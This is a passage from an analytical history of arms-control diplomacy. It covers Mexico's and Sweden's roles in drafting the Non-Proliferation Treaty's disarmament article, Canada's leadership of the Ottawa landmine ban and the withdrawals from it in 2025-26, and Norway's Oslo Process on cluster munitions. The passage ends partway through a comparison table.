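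The zone gave Mexico experience in drafting and a reason to watch the wording of the global treaty closely. The *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968) records the Mexican president's instructions to his delegation for the final debate in the General Assembly. The delegation was to seek changes that would win the treaty more support, mediate between Latin American governments that disagreed, and keep the text from disrupting the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

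Jorge Castañeda, who led the Mexican delegation in Geneva, presented four proposals on 19 September 1967. He called the superpowers' draft "on the whole clearly satisfactory" and praised Articles I and II, but objected that it did not strike an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. In 1965 the General Assembly had made that balance one of the five principles in the negotiating committee's mandate.

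The August draft already had an article on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and his first proposal was to add an obligation to help other countries develop it. A telegram to the US State Department gives the Mexican wording, under which parties able to do so would have a "duty" to contribute to the nuclear industries of other countries, especially those without nuclear weapons. Neither superpower would accept the word. Over lunch in October, Castañeda suggested "shall contribute" instead, and the American negotiator Adrian Fisher insisted on adding "cooperate". The final article says that such parties shall "co-operate in contributing", a much vaguer obligation.

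The second proposal dealt with peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for large construction projects. Since the treaty would forbid non-nuclear states to make the explosive devices, Mexico wanted the nuclear powers to supply the benefits cheaply and without discrimination, through international bodies in which non-nuclear states had adequate representation. The superpowers accepted the principle but loosened the arrangements, and the proposal became Article V. Burr calls the article virtually a dead letter, because the United States regarded the devices as no different from weapons. Mexico's representative had himself told the committee that the devices could serve as weapons and that the treaty should prohibit them.

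The proposal on nuclear-free zones was the least contested. It stated that the treaty did not affect states' right to conclude regional agreements like the Treaty of Tlatelolco, and both superpowers agreed to it at their first full discussion. It became Article VII, which later supported zones in the South Pacific and Africa.

The last proposal would have obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Fisher still preferred a stronger preamble. His Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, wanted to include the article. He said that "we will be negotiating here for many years" and that admitting this in the treaty would do no harm. Roshchin offered a redraft, and the two delegations spent the next six weeks on the wording.

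The co-chairmen had good reasons to oblige Mexico. The American delegation reported on 28 September that Mexico's proposals raised problems but were also "opportunities" to show that the treaty met reasonable requests. It thought many non-aligned states would take the response as a test of whether the co-chairmen meant to force a finished text on them. These states had received the proposals very favourably, although India and Brazil thought they did not go far enough. The American government had also annoyed them by announcing, a few days before Castañeda spoke, that it would build a limited defence against ballistic missiles. They took this to mean that the nuclear powers would keep arming while the treaty restricted everyone else.

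### From Mexico's draft to Article VI

The article that came out of these talks is shorter than Mexico's and requires less. The table sets Mexico's text, as Burr reproduces it, beside the final wording in *Text of the Treaty*, the copy kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

| Point | Mexico's draft, September 1967 | Article VI, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must negotiate | Each nuclear-weapon state | Every party |
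| Pace | "with all speed and perseverance" | An end to the nuclear arms race "at an early date"; no date for disarmament |
| Purpose of the talks | "to arrive at further agreements" | Negotiations in good faith "on effective measures" |
| Measures named | Ban on all tests, end to manufacture, liquidation of stockpiles, elimination of weapons and their means of delivery | End of the nuclear arms race, and nuclear disarmament |
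| General and complete disarmament | Reach agreement on a treaty | Negotiate on a treaty |

The American delegation objected to "all speed" because non-nuclear states might use the phrase at a review conference to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their obligations. Fisher opposed the list of measures, saying that he and the Soviets could never agree on one. He also could not support abolishing nuclear weapons before general disarmament, since NATO relied on them to offset Soviet conventional forces. The United States wanted the article to mention verification, but the Soviets thought this would make non-nuclear states suspicious. In October the State Department settled for "effective measures". The Soviets gave up the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". One of their delegates argued that this would suit Alva Myrdal, the head of the Swedish delegation, who held that all parties should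 have the same disarmament obligation.

When the co-chairmen tabled a complete draft on 18 January 1968, with the Mexican articles in it, Myrdal complained that it had weakened the duties of the nuclear powers. On 8 February she proposed restoring the word "nuclear", adding "at an early date", and mentioning a complete ban on nuclear tests somewhere in the treaty. The State Department welcomed the "moderation and reasonableness" of these changes and wanted to accept them with as little alteration as possible, mainly to win non-aligned votes. The Soviet Union agreed on 10 March. The test ban went into the preamble, only as a declared aim.

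Sweden's few words mattered because without them a government could have argued that talks on conventional forces satisfied the article. Even so, Shaker calls the improvements of March 1968 "very meagre" beside the amendments delegations had submitted. As a delegate from a non-aligned country he had wanted more, but the comparison with Mexico's draft supports his judgment. Mexico's text specified what was to be abolished and put the duty on the states that had it. Under the final text the nuclear powers need only negotiate in good faith, and they can say that every other party shares the obligation.

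The gain for Mexico and Sweden was having a binding article on disarmament at all. Until late September the United States had wanted to deal with the subject only in the preamble. Whether the article depended on Mexico is less certain. The American delegation expected strong pressure for one from "virtually all non-aligned and our allies", and William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, described the Mexican amendments as a "fall-back for which we have been preparing". Some other government would probably have asked for a disarmament article before the treaty was finished. Mexico asked first and supplied a text, and because it liked the rest of the treaty, the superpowers could meet its wishes without reopening Articles I and II.

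The superpowers tried to limit further bargaining. Pakistan had proposed a conference of non-nuclear states, and the superpowers feared that opponents of the treaty would use it to organise. They campaigned successfully to postpone it until after the treaty had opened for signature. The March draft went to the General Assembly as a joint American and Soviet text, and the ENDC avoided presenting it in its report as the work of the whole committee. For the debate in New York, American officials planned to isolate the "near-nuclear" states, such as India, from the large majority that had no prospect of building a bomb.

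The sponsors only partly succeeded in heading off new Mexican amendments in the General Assembly. On 31 May they revised Articles IV and V to meet the wishes of developing countries. They also softened the resolution so that the Assembly would "commend" the treaty rather than "endorse" it, as in the earlier draft, according to the United Nations record of the debate. The resolution passed on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The IAEA lists Brazil, France and India among the states that abstained.

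### What Sweden's expertise added

Sweden knew far more about nuclear weapons than Mexico, which had never tried to acquire them. Sweden's defence research institute began studying them in 1945, and successive governments kept open the option of building a bomb until the country signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968. In February 1966, State Department planners surveyed the weapons potential of several key countries and grouped Sweden with India, Israel, Japan and West Germany. Signing the treaty therefore meant giving up a real option for Sweden but not for Mexico.

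Sweden's option to build nuclear weapons should have given it more leverage, but it did not use that option as a threat. An American memorandum of September 1967 reported that the Swedes had no major problems with the draft, did not ask for a promise of protection and accepted the ban on peaceful explosions. It also predicted that they would not press for clearer disarmament obligations, but Myrdal did so five months later.

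Sweden's technical knowledge was most obviously useful on inspection. It wrote its own version of Article III to help the superpowers out of their deadlock, and it would have preferred the IAEA to inspect all parties, including the nuclear powers' civil plants. The co-chairmen solved the problem another way in January 1968, when the Soviet Union accepted an American formula from the previous November. This formula let the Euratom countries deal with the IAEA as a group and applied inspection only to non-nuclear states. The Swedish draft may have helped to keep the discussion going, but there is little sign that it determined the outcome.

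Myrdal's successful amendments, however, required no knowledge of physics, and a Mexican or Nigerian delegate could have proposed the same words. Her standing as an expert may have made the State Department more willing to call them reasonable, although the department itself gave votes as the reason.

Technical expertise mattered more in the effort to ban nuclear tests than in the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The partial test ban of 1963 did not cover underground explosions, largely because the superpowers disagreed about how many inspections were necessary to tell a test from an earthquake. Seismologists could narrow this disagreement because it was partly about facts. From the mid-1960s Sweden proposed that countries pool their seismic records, so that governments other than the superpowers could judge whether a test had taken place. In 1976 the Geneva committee followed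 a Swedish proposal and set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. Swedish scientists chaired the group for the next twenty years. Its trials provided much of the basis for the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

The monitoring network now works, though the treaty it serves has never entered into force. Swedish scientists could weaken the argument that a test ban could not be verified, but they could not make the nuclear powers want one. Still, Mexico could not have done the scientists' work. A broker without technical knowledge can write political obligations and collect votes for them, as Mexico did with a disarmament article and a regional treaty, but it has to rely on others once governments disagree about what instruments can detect. Myrdal and García Robles shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982 for their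 work on disarmament.

### How the bargain has held

India, which served with Mexico and Sweden in the ENDC, never joined the treaty. In late 1967 Canada's high commissioner warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that refusing to sign could cost India Canadian economic aid and nuclear cooperation. She replied that, with China and Pakistan as neighbours, she saw no alternative to keeping the option of making nuclear weapons. In April 1968 the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, Vikram Sarabhai, told an American official that he might change his mind in return for a freeze on the superpowers' nuclear forces, stronger guarantees against nuclear attack, and one rule on peaceful explosions for all countries. The freeze amounted to a firmer version of Article VI, so Mexico's original text would have gone some way to meet him. But Sarabhai opposed an Indian weapons programme, while Gandhi wanted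 to keep the option because of China, and no disarmament article acceptable to the superpowers could have removed that reason.

Pakistan would not sign unless India did. In 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, and both countries later built arsenals. Israel also stayed outside the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. The National Security Archive finds that five more countries built the bomb after 1968, including South Africa, which gave up its weapons. American intelligence had feared that fifteen would. Scholars disagree about how much of the difference is due to the treaty. The Norwegian analysts Maerli and Lodgaard believe the number would have been much higher without it. The political scientist Etel Solingen gives more weight to domestic politics, especially what leaders needed to stay in power.

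The parties have argued since the beginning over what Article VI requires on disarmament. The nuclear powers point to the reductions since the Cold War, which by 2018 had cut the American and Russian arsenals by about 85%, according to Burr. Many non-nuclear states reply that thousands of warheads remain and that programmes to modernise them are incompatible with the article. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must both pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. Its opinion is not binding, and the article contains no deadline or named measure that critics could cite. Many non-nuclear states, frustrated by this, later sought a separate ban.

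The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. Japan, Sweden, Italy and Romania were among the states that had asked for regular reviews, to check whether the nuclear powers were keeping their commitments. But the conferences seek consensus on a final document, so a nuclear power can block a finding against itself.

The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, like those of 2015 and 2022. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, put forward four versions, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), and did not ask for a decision on the last. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the conflict over Iran as the main cause. The disputed paragraph at first mentioned Iran's failure to comply with the treaty. By the final day it said only that Iran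 must never develop nuclear weapons, and the parties still could not agree on it.

The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) says the review conference deadlocked because the United States insisted on including references to Iran. Iran also blamed the United States. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural text on improving the reviews. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue had also deadlocked each of the two previous conferences, and argues that reviews should not focus on such issues.

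The failure of 2026 was therefore not simply a verdict on Article VI, but agreement on Iran would not have produced much disarmament either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February. An early draft called on the two countries to begin negotiating a successor, which is close to what Article VI already obliges them to do. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the call was gone from the text by the last day.

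## Canada and the ban on anti-personnel mines

The first attempt to deal with landmines after the Cold War required consensus, the same rule that has left three NPT reviews in a row without a document. An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when someone steps on or touches it, and it can stay live for decades. A CCW protocol of 1980 limits how armies may lay such mines. By the early 1990s, surgeons of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and aid workers were warning that these limits did little to protect civilians. Lawson (1997), a Canadian foreign ministry official who worked on the ban, gives the estimates of the time: up to 25,000 deaths and injuries a year, and at least 110 million mines in the ground in 70 countries. Nobody had counted the mines, and the estimate of 110 million was probably much too high. A mine cost about $3 to make and as much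 as $800 to clear.

### Why the CCW talks produced no ban

The parties to the CCW met in Vienna in the autumn of 1995 to revise the protocol, and finished in Geneva the following May. Pressure for a complete ban was already strong. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which six non-governmental organisations had founded in 1992, had grown to more than 350 groups in 23 countries, and the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, supported a ban in his address to the conference. But any party could block a change. Russia and China rejected a ban, while the United States, Britain and France accepted one in principle but wanted to keep their mines for the time being.

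The parties could agree only on tighter limits. Under the amended protocol, every anti-personnel mine must be detectable with a metal detector, and mines laid outside fenced and guarded fields must destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period. States could put off the main technical rules for nine years. Lawson objected that the protocol still treated the weapon as legitimate. Unlike a total ban, which would at least have applied the same rule to everyone, the protocol also required more of poorer armies than of American forces. The Americans already had self-destructing mines, whereas poorer armies mostly had simple ones that last.

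### From Ottawa to Oslo

Before the Geneva talks ended, Canada had decided that limits on mines would not work. On 17 January 1996 it announced its support for a ban and suspended its production, transfer and use of mines. When the Geneva session closed in May, Canadian officials said they would host a meeting that autumn for governments that wanted to go further.

Any government could send observers to the meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, but only those that endorsed the planned declaration in favour of a ban could take part fully. Opponents of a ban could therefore listen, but they could not weaken the declaration as they had weakened the protocol. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, the official history on the treaty's website, counts 50 participating states, while Lawson counts 74 in attendance because he includes the observers.

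Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, used his closing speech to invite delegates to negotiate a treaty and sign it by December 1997. They had expected to leave with only the declaration and a plan of action. Axworthy had no mandate from the United Nations and had not warned most of the governments present. His invitation began the Ottawa Process, a standalone negotiation that Norway later copied for cluster munitions.

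According to Lawson, Canadian officials believed that success depended on keeping to Axworthy's deadline and on holding a series of meetings where campaigners and journalists could press governments directly. A reluctant government could delay for years in the CCW without attracting much notice, but under the deadline it had to decide within fourteen months, in front of its own voters, whether to send a minister to Ottawa.

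Austria supplied the draft convention, which its embassies were circulating by November 1996. Three meetings in 1997 prepared for the formal negotiation.

| Meeting | Main business | States |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa, October 1996 | Declaration for a ban; Axworthy's invitation | 50, and 24 observers |
| Vienna, February 1997 | Comments on the Austrian draft | 111 |
| Bonn, April 1997 | Verification | 121 |
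| Brussels, June 1997 | Declaration accepting the Austrian draft as the basis for talks | 154, of which 97 signed |
| Oslo, September 1997 | Negotiation and adoption | About 90 with full rights |
| Ottawa, December 1997 | Signature | 122 |

The process also had some legitimacy from the United Nations. In December 1996 the General Assembly called for a binding ban "as soon as possible", by 155 votes to none with 10 abstentions. The United States had sponsored the resolution, which did not specify a forum. All five permanent members of the Security Council wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, where each would have a veto, but the Conference never agreed to start negotiations.

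The meeting in Bonn showed that the ban's supporters disagreed most about verification. Germany presented options for a verification scheme, and some governments considered detailed verification essential. Others replied that the agreement was humanitarian and that a clear prohibition mattered most. The second group largely prevailed. The treaty requires annual reports and allows the parties to send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, but creates no inspectorate. In June 1998 the ICBL set up its own research network, Landmine Monitor, which has done most of the monitoring since. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) states that it is "not a technical verification system" and relies largely on public information.

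By the eve of the Brussels meeting, more than 70 governments had promised support. Campaigners in Britain and France had made the ban an election issue that spring, and the new governments of both countries joined the process. States had to sign the Brussels declaration to have full rights at the Oslo negotiations, so the states negotiating the treaty had already accepted its purpose. Lawson puts their number at 107, including supporters who could not attend.

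### What the United States wanted at Oslo

The United States joined the talks only in August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened. It had promised to work for a ban, but its generals relied on mines to defend South Korea and to protect their anti-tank minefields from soldiers trying to clear them by hand. Its delegation therefore came to Oslo with a package of proposed changes to Austria's draft.

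| Subject | American proposal | The treaty as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | An exception for mines there | No exception for any place |
| Definition | Leave out anti-personnel mines delivered together with anti-tank mines | Includes them; leaves out only vehicle mines, even if they have a device against tampering |
| Start of obligations | Entry into force only after 60 ratifications, including all five permanent members, or a nine-year delay for states that wanted one | Entry into force after any 40 ratifications, with no such delay |
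| Withdrawal | A right to leave that would also work in wartime | Six months' notice, but a state at war stays in until the war is over |
| Verification | Stronger provisions | Reports, questions and fact-finding missions |

The United States had little leverage because the conference could adopt any text by a two-thirds majority. It could not block the treaty by refusing its consent, so it had to win over other delegations. Near the end, the chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, gave the Americans an extra day while President Bill Clinton and Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, looked for a compromise by telephone, but too few delegations changed their positions. On 17 September the Americans withdrew their proposals, and the conference formally adopted the treaty the next day without a vote.

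Most delegations feared that one exception would lead to others. If Korea was a special case, India and Pakistan could say the same of their border, and so could any state with a hostile neighbour. The ICBL had campaigned against all exceptions and reservations, and its members were in Oslo to press governments to allow none. The demand on withdrawal was hard to reconcile with the treaty's purpose, because a state that could leave once a war began could lay mines just when it wanted them.

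The United States had a better case on the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The treaty let other countries keep anti-tank mines with devices that explode when someone tampers with them, and the American anti-personnel mines in mixed systems did much the same job. Clinton complained that others could protect their anti-tank mines but the United States could not. However, the American mines lay separately on the ground and could kill someone who had never touched an anti-tank mine, so exempting them would have made the ban depend on how manufacturers packaged the mines.

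Refusing the American demands kept the world's strongest military power out of the treaty and gave other governments an easy excuse for staying out. The benefits of accepting them are less clear. A rule that required all five permanent members to join would have kept the treaty from ever entering into force, since Russia and China have not joined. The nine-year delay was a more serious offer. With it, the United States might have been a full party by about 2008. But in 2004 President George W. Bush gave up the aim of joining, and his government might also have left a treaty the country had already signed. Meanwhile, the other parties would have had to accept American mines in Korea and whatever similar delays their own neighbours claimed.

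### Canada's part in the result

Lawson, a Canadian official, writes that Canada was leading a coalition. This is a fair description, though one his position would lead us to expect. The campaign and the Red Cross, not Canada, had put landmines on the agenda by 1995. The campaign used publicity and lobbying, and the Red Cross used medical evidence from its own hospitals. In 1996 the Red Cross also published a study of past wars, supported by serving and retired officers, which found that mines had rarely decided the outcome. The study helped politicians facing objections from their own defence ministries.

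Other states also did much of the diplomatic work. Austria wrote the drafts, and its diplomat Thomas Hajnoczi chaired the Vienna meeting. Germany, Belgium and Norway hosted conferences, and South Africa provided the chairman at Oslo. Mexico, the Philippines and others helped organise support in their regions, which made it harder to dismiss the ban as a Western project. Survivors and campaigners secured a provision on help for victims, which was absent from Austria's first three drafts and from all earlier multilateral arms control agreements.

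Canada's distinctive contribution was to invite other governments back to sign a treaty by a set date. By Moravcsik's test, a broker matters only if few others could have done its job. Hosting therefore counts for little here, because Belgium, Norway or Austria could have held the same conferences. The deadline counts for more because, although any of those governments could have set one, none had, and Axworthy risked a public failure if only a few small countries came back to sign. Canada also had good access to Washington and other NATO capitals, although this did not bring the United States into the treaty. The Nobel Committee gave the 1997 Peace Prize to the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, and not to any government.

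Canada kept some of its mines until a month before the signing ceremony. Critics had called this hypocrisy, but there is little sign that other governments minded. The number of states taking part in the process grew from 50 to 107 while Canada still held part of its stockpile. Canada had stopped making mines before it asked other states to, and by December 1997 it could present itself as a state that had given them up.

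Canada lost little by giving up mines, however, because its only land neighbour is the ally that guarantees its security. Its example therefore did little to show that Finland or South Korea could manage without them. Canada also took care to protect the alliance, declaring when it ratified the treaty that its soldiers would not break it merely by taking part in joint operations with forces that use mines.

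### Parties, stockpiles and casualties

The treaty had 166 parties in late 2025, after the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined. Lebanon has since joined and five states have left, leaving 162. Stockpile destruction is the treaty's clearest success. According to the ICBL, 94 parties have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece and Ukraine still had stocks long after their deadlines of 2008 and 2010.

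Clearing mines from the ground has gone more slowly. In 2014 the parties set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five have finished since then. Of the 32 parties with clearance deadlines still running, 26 have been clearing mines for twenty years or more.

Recorded casualties fell to about 3,500 in 2013 but have since risen. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. This total includes victims of other unexploded munitions and of home-made mines, which armed groups have laid in many countries. It is far below the estimated 25,000 a year of the early 1990s, but the size of the real fall is uncertain because the recent figure includes only recorded cases.

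Half of the casualties in 2025 occurred in two countries that never joined the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where civilians were returning to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government. Among the treaty's parties, Afghanistan had the most, with almost 500, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The treaty has probably reduced the number of victims, mainly by removing many mines from armouries and paying for clearance, but it has had little effect on wars fought by governments and groups outside it.

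### The conduct of Russia, China and the United States

Russia has used anti-personnel mines throughout Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in February 2022. In December 2024 it cast the only vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. 173 states voted in favor, and 14, including the United States, abstained. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. The ICBL reports no recent use by China and does not list it among the countries actively producing mines, though China has never promised to stop production permanently.

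American policy has changed with almost every president. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, points out that US forces operated for nearly 30 years without anti-personnel mines while their government gradually moved closer to the treaty's rules. The stigma the ban created may partly explain this. The kind of war the United States was fighting may also have contributed, since mines are of little use to an army occupying a country and patrolling its roads.

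President Donald Trump's first administration loosened US limits on anti-personnel mines in 2020. Mercado, a senior defence official, called mines "a vital tool in conventional warfare" in the Pentagon's statement and argued that self-destruct mechanisms made them safe enough for civilians. Joe Biden restored the limits in 2022, except for Korea, then broke that policy in late 2024 by sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty.

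On 2 December 2025 the United States again dropped its limits on landmines. A memorandum from the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon is now called, justified a review of landmine policy by describing the security environment as one of the most dangerous in American history. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth called the change a "force multiplier", asked for a new policy within 90 days and wanted to lift the geographical limits on use.

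In March 2026 the United States may have dropped mines on Iran. According to that year's Landmine Monitor, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), researchers found visual evidence of anti-vehicle mines from the American Gator system in or near populated areas. The White House would not comment. Gator scatters anti-personnel and anti-tank mines together, and the American delegation tried to exempt such mixed systems at Oslo. The evidence from Iran concerns only the anti-vehicle mines.

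### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland were the first states to leave the treaty. All five border Russia and joined fairly late, between 2003 and 2012.

According to the ICBL, the three Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The withdrawals took effect six months later, by the end of December for the Baltic states, on 10 January 2026 for Finland and on 20 February for Poland.

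The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states announced the policy together on 18 March 2025. They said that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed the freedom to choose any weapon that might help them defend NATO's eastern border. Finland followed on 1 April. Its prime minister acknowledged that the country faced no immediate military threat but said it wanted to prepare for a more dangerous future. Less than six months earlier, Finland had joined the other Nordic states in urging every country to join the ban without delay.

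Some of these countries' own commanders had recently advised the opposite. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces reviewed whether to leave the treaty and recommended staying. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines do little against mechanised troops, that guarding minefields around the clock takes many soldiers, and that more modern weapons can do the same job. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. In 2022 Finland's forces had described anti-personnel mines as neither critical nor necessary. The ICBL emphasises these statements. They weaken the claim that the armies needed the weapon, though not the ministers' broader argument for keeping every option open.

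Critics also question whether mines work. The ICRC cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq laid nearly nine million landmines to delay an attack for days, but American and allied forces broke through in hours. However, Iraqi troops had been under air attack for weeks and barely defended the minefields. In the summer of 2023, dense Russian minefields covered by constant fire badly slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive. Those minefields combined anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, so this example does not show how much the anti-personnel mines contributed.

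The departures are already leading to new production. The National reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, more than a quarter of the number that all the parties have destroyed. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting them to allies. Finland plans to start making a million in 2028. Mediafax's Romanian report *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa* says that Lithuania has also said it will resume production, and that Finland's army promises to map any mines it lays and plan for their removal.

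At least 22 parties, the African Group and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, objected to the withdrawals, and Axworthy signed an appeal against them. The ICBL still called the public reaction "relatively muted". The five states acted legally, because the treaty allows any party at peace to leave on six months' notice.

Ukraine could not leave the treaty during the war, because a state at war can give notice but its withdrawal does not take effect until the fighting ends. On 18 July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said Ukraine could not remain bound by rules that did not restrict its enemy.

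Ukraine's legal case rests on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which in narrow circumstances lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argues that it joined the ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. The ICBL overstates Article 73 when it replies that the article rules out this argument in wartime, since the article only leaves open how the outbreak of war affects a treaty. The ICBL's other argument is much better. The mine ban forbids use "under any circumstances", permits no reservations and deals expressly with parties at war, so the states that negotiated it foresaw Ukraine's situation.

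Landmine Monitor therefore treats the suspension as unlawful and Ukraine as still bound by every provision. Its 2026 edition finds that Ukraine is producing and using anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones. Russia, which has not joined the treaty, uses anti-personnel mines far more extensively.

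## Norway and the ban on cluster munitions

Russia and Ukraine have fired cluster munitions at each other since 2022, and neither has joined the treaty that bans them. Many of the submunitions these weapons scatter fail to explode and can kill anyone who disturbs them years later.

Governments first tried to ban cluster munitions in 1974, after American aircraft had dropped them in large numbers on Indochina. In a working paper at a diplomatic conference on the laws of war, seven states, including Sweden and Norway, proposed a ban on fragmentation weapons "primarily suited for use against personnel", as quoted in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *History*. The conference did not adopt the ban. The effort led instead to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but none of its five protocols restricts cluster munitions.

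### The deadlock of November 2006

The closest the CCW came to restricting cluster munitions was a 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions, which deals with clearing up after a war and does not limit what armies may fire. At the end of 2005, after two years of negotiation, Russia and China rejected another protocol, on anti-vehicle mines, so there was little reason to expect them to accept one on cluster munitions.

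In the summer of 2006, Israel fought a 34-day war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Both sides used cluster munitions, and Israel fired huge numbers of them in the last three days. When people came home, hundreds of thousands of unexploded submunitions lay in villages, fields and orchards.

The CCW parties met in Geneva that November for their five-yearly review. The UN Secretary-General urged them to agree on new rules, but they agreed only to hold a meeting of experts on how existing law applied to cluster munitions. On the last day Norway announced it would organise a conference of its own (United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2012).

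Norway had made up its mind before the deadlock. The fullest account is *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009). The Norwegian government paid for this history and Borrie attended many of the meetings, but he is frank about how awkward Norway's position was. Its parliament had asked the government in 2001 to support efforts towards a ban, and in 2005 the state oil fund stopped investing in companies that made cluster munitions. Meanwhile, the army kept tens of thousands of artillery shells full of submunitions, which it called "cargo ammunition" and said were not cluster munitions.

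A new coalition took office in October 2005, promising to work for an international ban. Its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had previously led the Norwegian Red Cross. The following spring, Tormod Strand, a television journalist, and Grethe Østern of the mine-clearing organisation Norwegian People's Aid established that the army's shells were cluster munitions. The defence minister suspended their use in June. On 3 November, four days before the CCW conference opened, the government extended the suspension until states could agree on a ban.

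Few other governments wanted to lead. Belgium had passed the first national ban in February 2006, but Borrie describes its diplomats as embarrassed by the law, and a change of government in Sweden seemed to rule Sweden out. Norway's initiative therefore counts for more by Moravcsik's test than hosting a conference usually does. It was also risky, since officials in Norway's foreign and defence ministries warned that the project would offend the United States, on which Norway relies for its defence.

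### From Oslo to Dublin

The negotiations that followed, known as the Oslo Process, copied the Ottawa Process on landmines by setting a deadline and holding a series of conferences. A core group of Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See ran the negotiations and wrote the drafts.

| Meeting | Main business | States |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo, February 2007 | Declaration promising a treaty by the end of 2008 | 46 endorsed it |
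| Lima, May 2007 | First text from the core group | 67 |
| Vienna, December 2007 | Revised text | 138 |
| Wellington, February 2008 | Draft convention; declaration accepting it as the basis for negotiation | 82 endorsed it |
| Dublin, May 2008 | Negotiation and adoption | 107 |

Three times as many states attended the Vienna meeting as had endorsed the Oslo declaration. Regional meetings in Cambodia, Costa Rica, Serbia, Belgium, Zambia and Mexico helped build support, and the one in Belgrade was for countries that had cluster munitions on their soil. Most of the states that came owned none of the weapons.

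At Wellington the core group handled amendments in a way that favoured a strong treaty. States that held cluster munitions proposed many, but the group left its draft unchanged and collected them in a separate document. It sent both documents to Dublin, where the draft was the starting point and anyone who wanted to weaken it had to persuade the other delegations. As in the landmine talks, only states that had endorsed the preceding declaration could participate fully.

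The Oslo Process also revived the CCW. States that had blocked negotiations there now allowed some to begin, which gave them an alternative to offer governments considering joining Norway. Borrie's later thesis, *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (2012), reports that these talks ended in late 2011, when more than fifty states refused a draft that they thought would undermine the ban. The ban's supporters stopped this weaker treaty by using the consensus rule, which had protected the holders of cluster munitions for years.

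### How the definition reversed the burden of proof

Until 2006, governments had mostly tried to separate bad cluster munitions from good ones. Norway and Britain classed old air-dropped bombs as bad and newer artillery shells, whose submunitions had self-destruct devices, as good. They considered a type of submunition acceptable if no more than 1% failed to explode.

Under this approach critics had to prove that a particular model harmed civilians, usually without access to military data. Governments had the data but did not always examine the harm. For his 2005 report *Out of Balance*, the researcher Brian Rappert reviewed years of British official documents and parliamentary answers. He found that the government had gathered no information of its own about the harm its cluster munitions did, although it kept assuring Parliament that it had balanced that harm against military need.

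The Oslo declaration promised a ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Some governments took this to mean only the worst models, while campaigners took it to mean all of them, so both could sign up to further talks. The core group then drafted a definition that covered the whole category but left room in the text for exclusions. A government that wanted to keep one of its weapons had to propose an exclusion and show that the weapon did not cause such harm. Borrie calls this approach "define-and-ban" and argues that it allowed states with very different starting points to agree.

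Article 2 of the finished treaty keeps that order. It begins with any conventional munition designed to scatter explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It then excludes munitions that release only smoke, flares or chaff, those that produce electrical or electronic effects, and those meant solely for air defence. Finally, it excludes weapons that meet all five technical requirements, which are listed here with two artillery shells of the same calibre.

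| Requirement | French F.1 "Ogre" shell | Swedish-French BONUS shell |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 63 | 2 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 244 grams | About 6.5 kg |
| Each detects and attacks a single target | No | Yes, with sensors that search for a vehicle |
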